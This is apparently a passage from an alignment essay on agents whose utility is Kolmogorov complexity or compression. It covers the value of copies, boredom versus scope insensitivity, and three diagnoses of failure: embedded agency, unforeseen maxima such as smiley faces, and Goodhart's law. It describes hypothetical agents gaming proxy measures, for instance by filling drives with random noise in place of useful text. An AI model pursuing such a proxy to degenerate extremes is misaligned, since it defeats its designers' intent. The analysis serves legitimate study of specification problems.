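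The intuition is also weaker when the lives are bad. Another comment quotes Bostrom, who finds it "prima facie implausible and farfetched" that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. The complexity agent would hardly count the second victim, and one commenter accepts this, regarding two synchronised copies as one individual in two places.

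A LessWrong poll, *What value extra copies* (2010), asked how long people would spend digging a trench to create an identical copy of themselves that they would never meet. One answer suggested borrowing deduplication from data storage, where it stores two copies of a 100-megabyte file in little more than 100 megabytes. This approach uses a practical compressor in place of Kolmogorov complexity (K).

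The suggestion also covers copies that diverge, since the store has to record their differences. But under it, all differences of the same size count equally. A copy that lives another year counts the same as a copy that suffers random brain damage, if both changes take the same number of bits to record.

In a 2009 post, *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* (quoted in *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*), Wei Dai raised the wider question by asking how much we would pay to see a film once or a hundred times, and to save one stranger or a hundred. In both cases, most people would pay much less than a hundred times as much for the larger number. We call this boredom when it concerns films and think it reasonable, but when it concerns lives we call it scope insensitivity, and many people consider it a mistake. Wei Dai warned that any argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number should not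 apply equally to films.

K seems to explain the difference. A hundred showings of one film take only about seven more bits to describe than a single showing, while describing a hundred strangers means describing a hundred different lives. The compression agent fails Wei Dai's test because every repeat adds the film's full length to its score, so it never gets bored. The complexity agent does get bored, but only with repetition, so it would still watch a hundred hours of static, because no two hours are the same.

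### What went wrong

Three explanations of these failures are common, and they suggest different remedies.

The first diagnosis is that the fault lies in how the agent is embedded in its world. It fits the case of the device that hides a key and then reveals it, which defeats the reward for compression progress. Some people who still find that reward attractive accept this diagnosis. If the agent counted everything it built as part of itself, it would already have the key when the device revealed it, and it would learn nothing. On this view, the designer should correct the boundary between agent and world, and the agent could then safely pursue its goal to the limit.

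But the agent could ask a neighbour to choose the key. The explanation also doesn't apply to K or |x| − K(x), because an agent outside the drive that knew its contents perfectly would still prefer noise or zeros, respectively.

AI alignment researchers call the second fault an unforeseen maximum. For example, a designer rewards smiles, expecting the agent to make people happy, but the agent covers everything in reach with microscopic smiley faces. People tend to overlook such options because they look for actions that both score well and seem sensible. If the designer bans the option they missed, the agent often finds a similar one, as happened to the designer who banned the digits of pi and got the square root of 2.

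If the problem arises only at the maximum, the agent could settle for a score that is good enough. An agent with the complexity utility and a target of 0.7 billion bits would probably leave the encyclopedia alone if it acted only when its score was below the target. (Nobody can prove that the text meets the target, but it very likely does.) If the agent instead picked at random from all the contents that meet the target, it would almost certainly pick noise.

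The compression agent has the same problem. The encyclopedia meets a target of 7.1 billion bits, but so does any drive with just under 0.9 billion random bits followed by zeros. If encyclopedias of this size typically compress to 89 megabytes, there are more than 2^(180 million) times as many such drives as encyclopedias.

The third explanation is Goodhart's law. A measure that normally accompanies something good can stop doing so when people make it a target. For example, people usually welcome more gold but would not want a universe made entirely of it. On this account, an agent that optimises the measure only mildly should do some good, because the correlation holds for ordinary actions and fails only for extreme ones.

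K correlates only weakly with value, even before an agent optimises for it. It ranks a living cell above a salt crystal of the same size, but boiling a kettle raises the kettle's K by far more than the information in any library. Gentle optimisation pressure doesn't make the agent choose better actions either. Suppose the drive has some blank space and the agent wants to add just eight million bits to K. It could write about nine million characters of new articles, which is well over a million words. A noise source that delivers a billion bits a second could add the same amount in eight milliseconds, so an agent that wants to save effort will use the noise source from the start.
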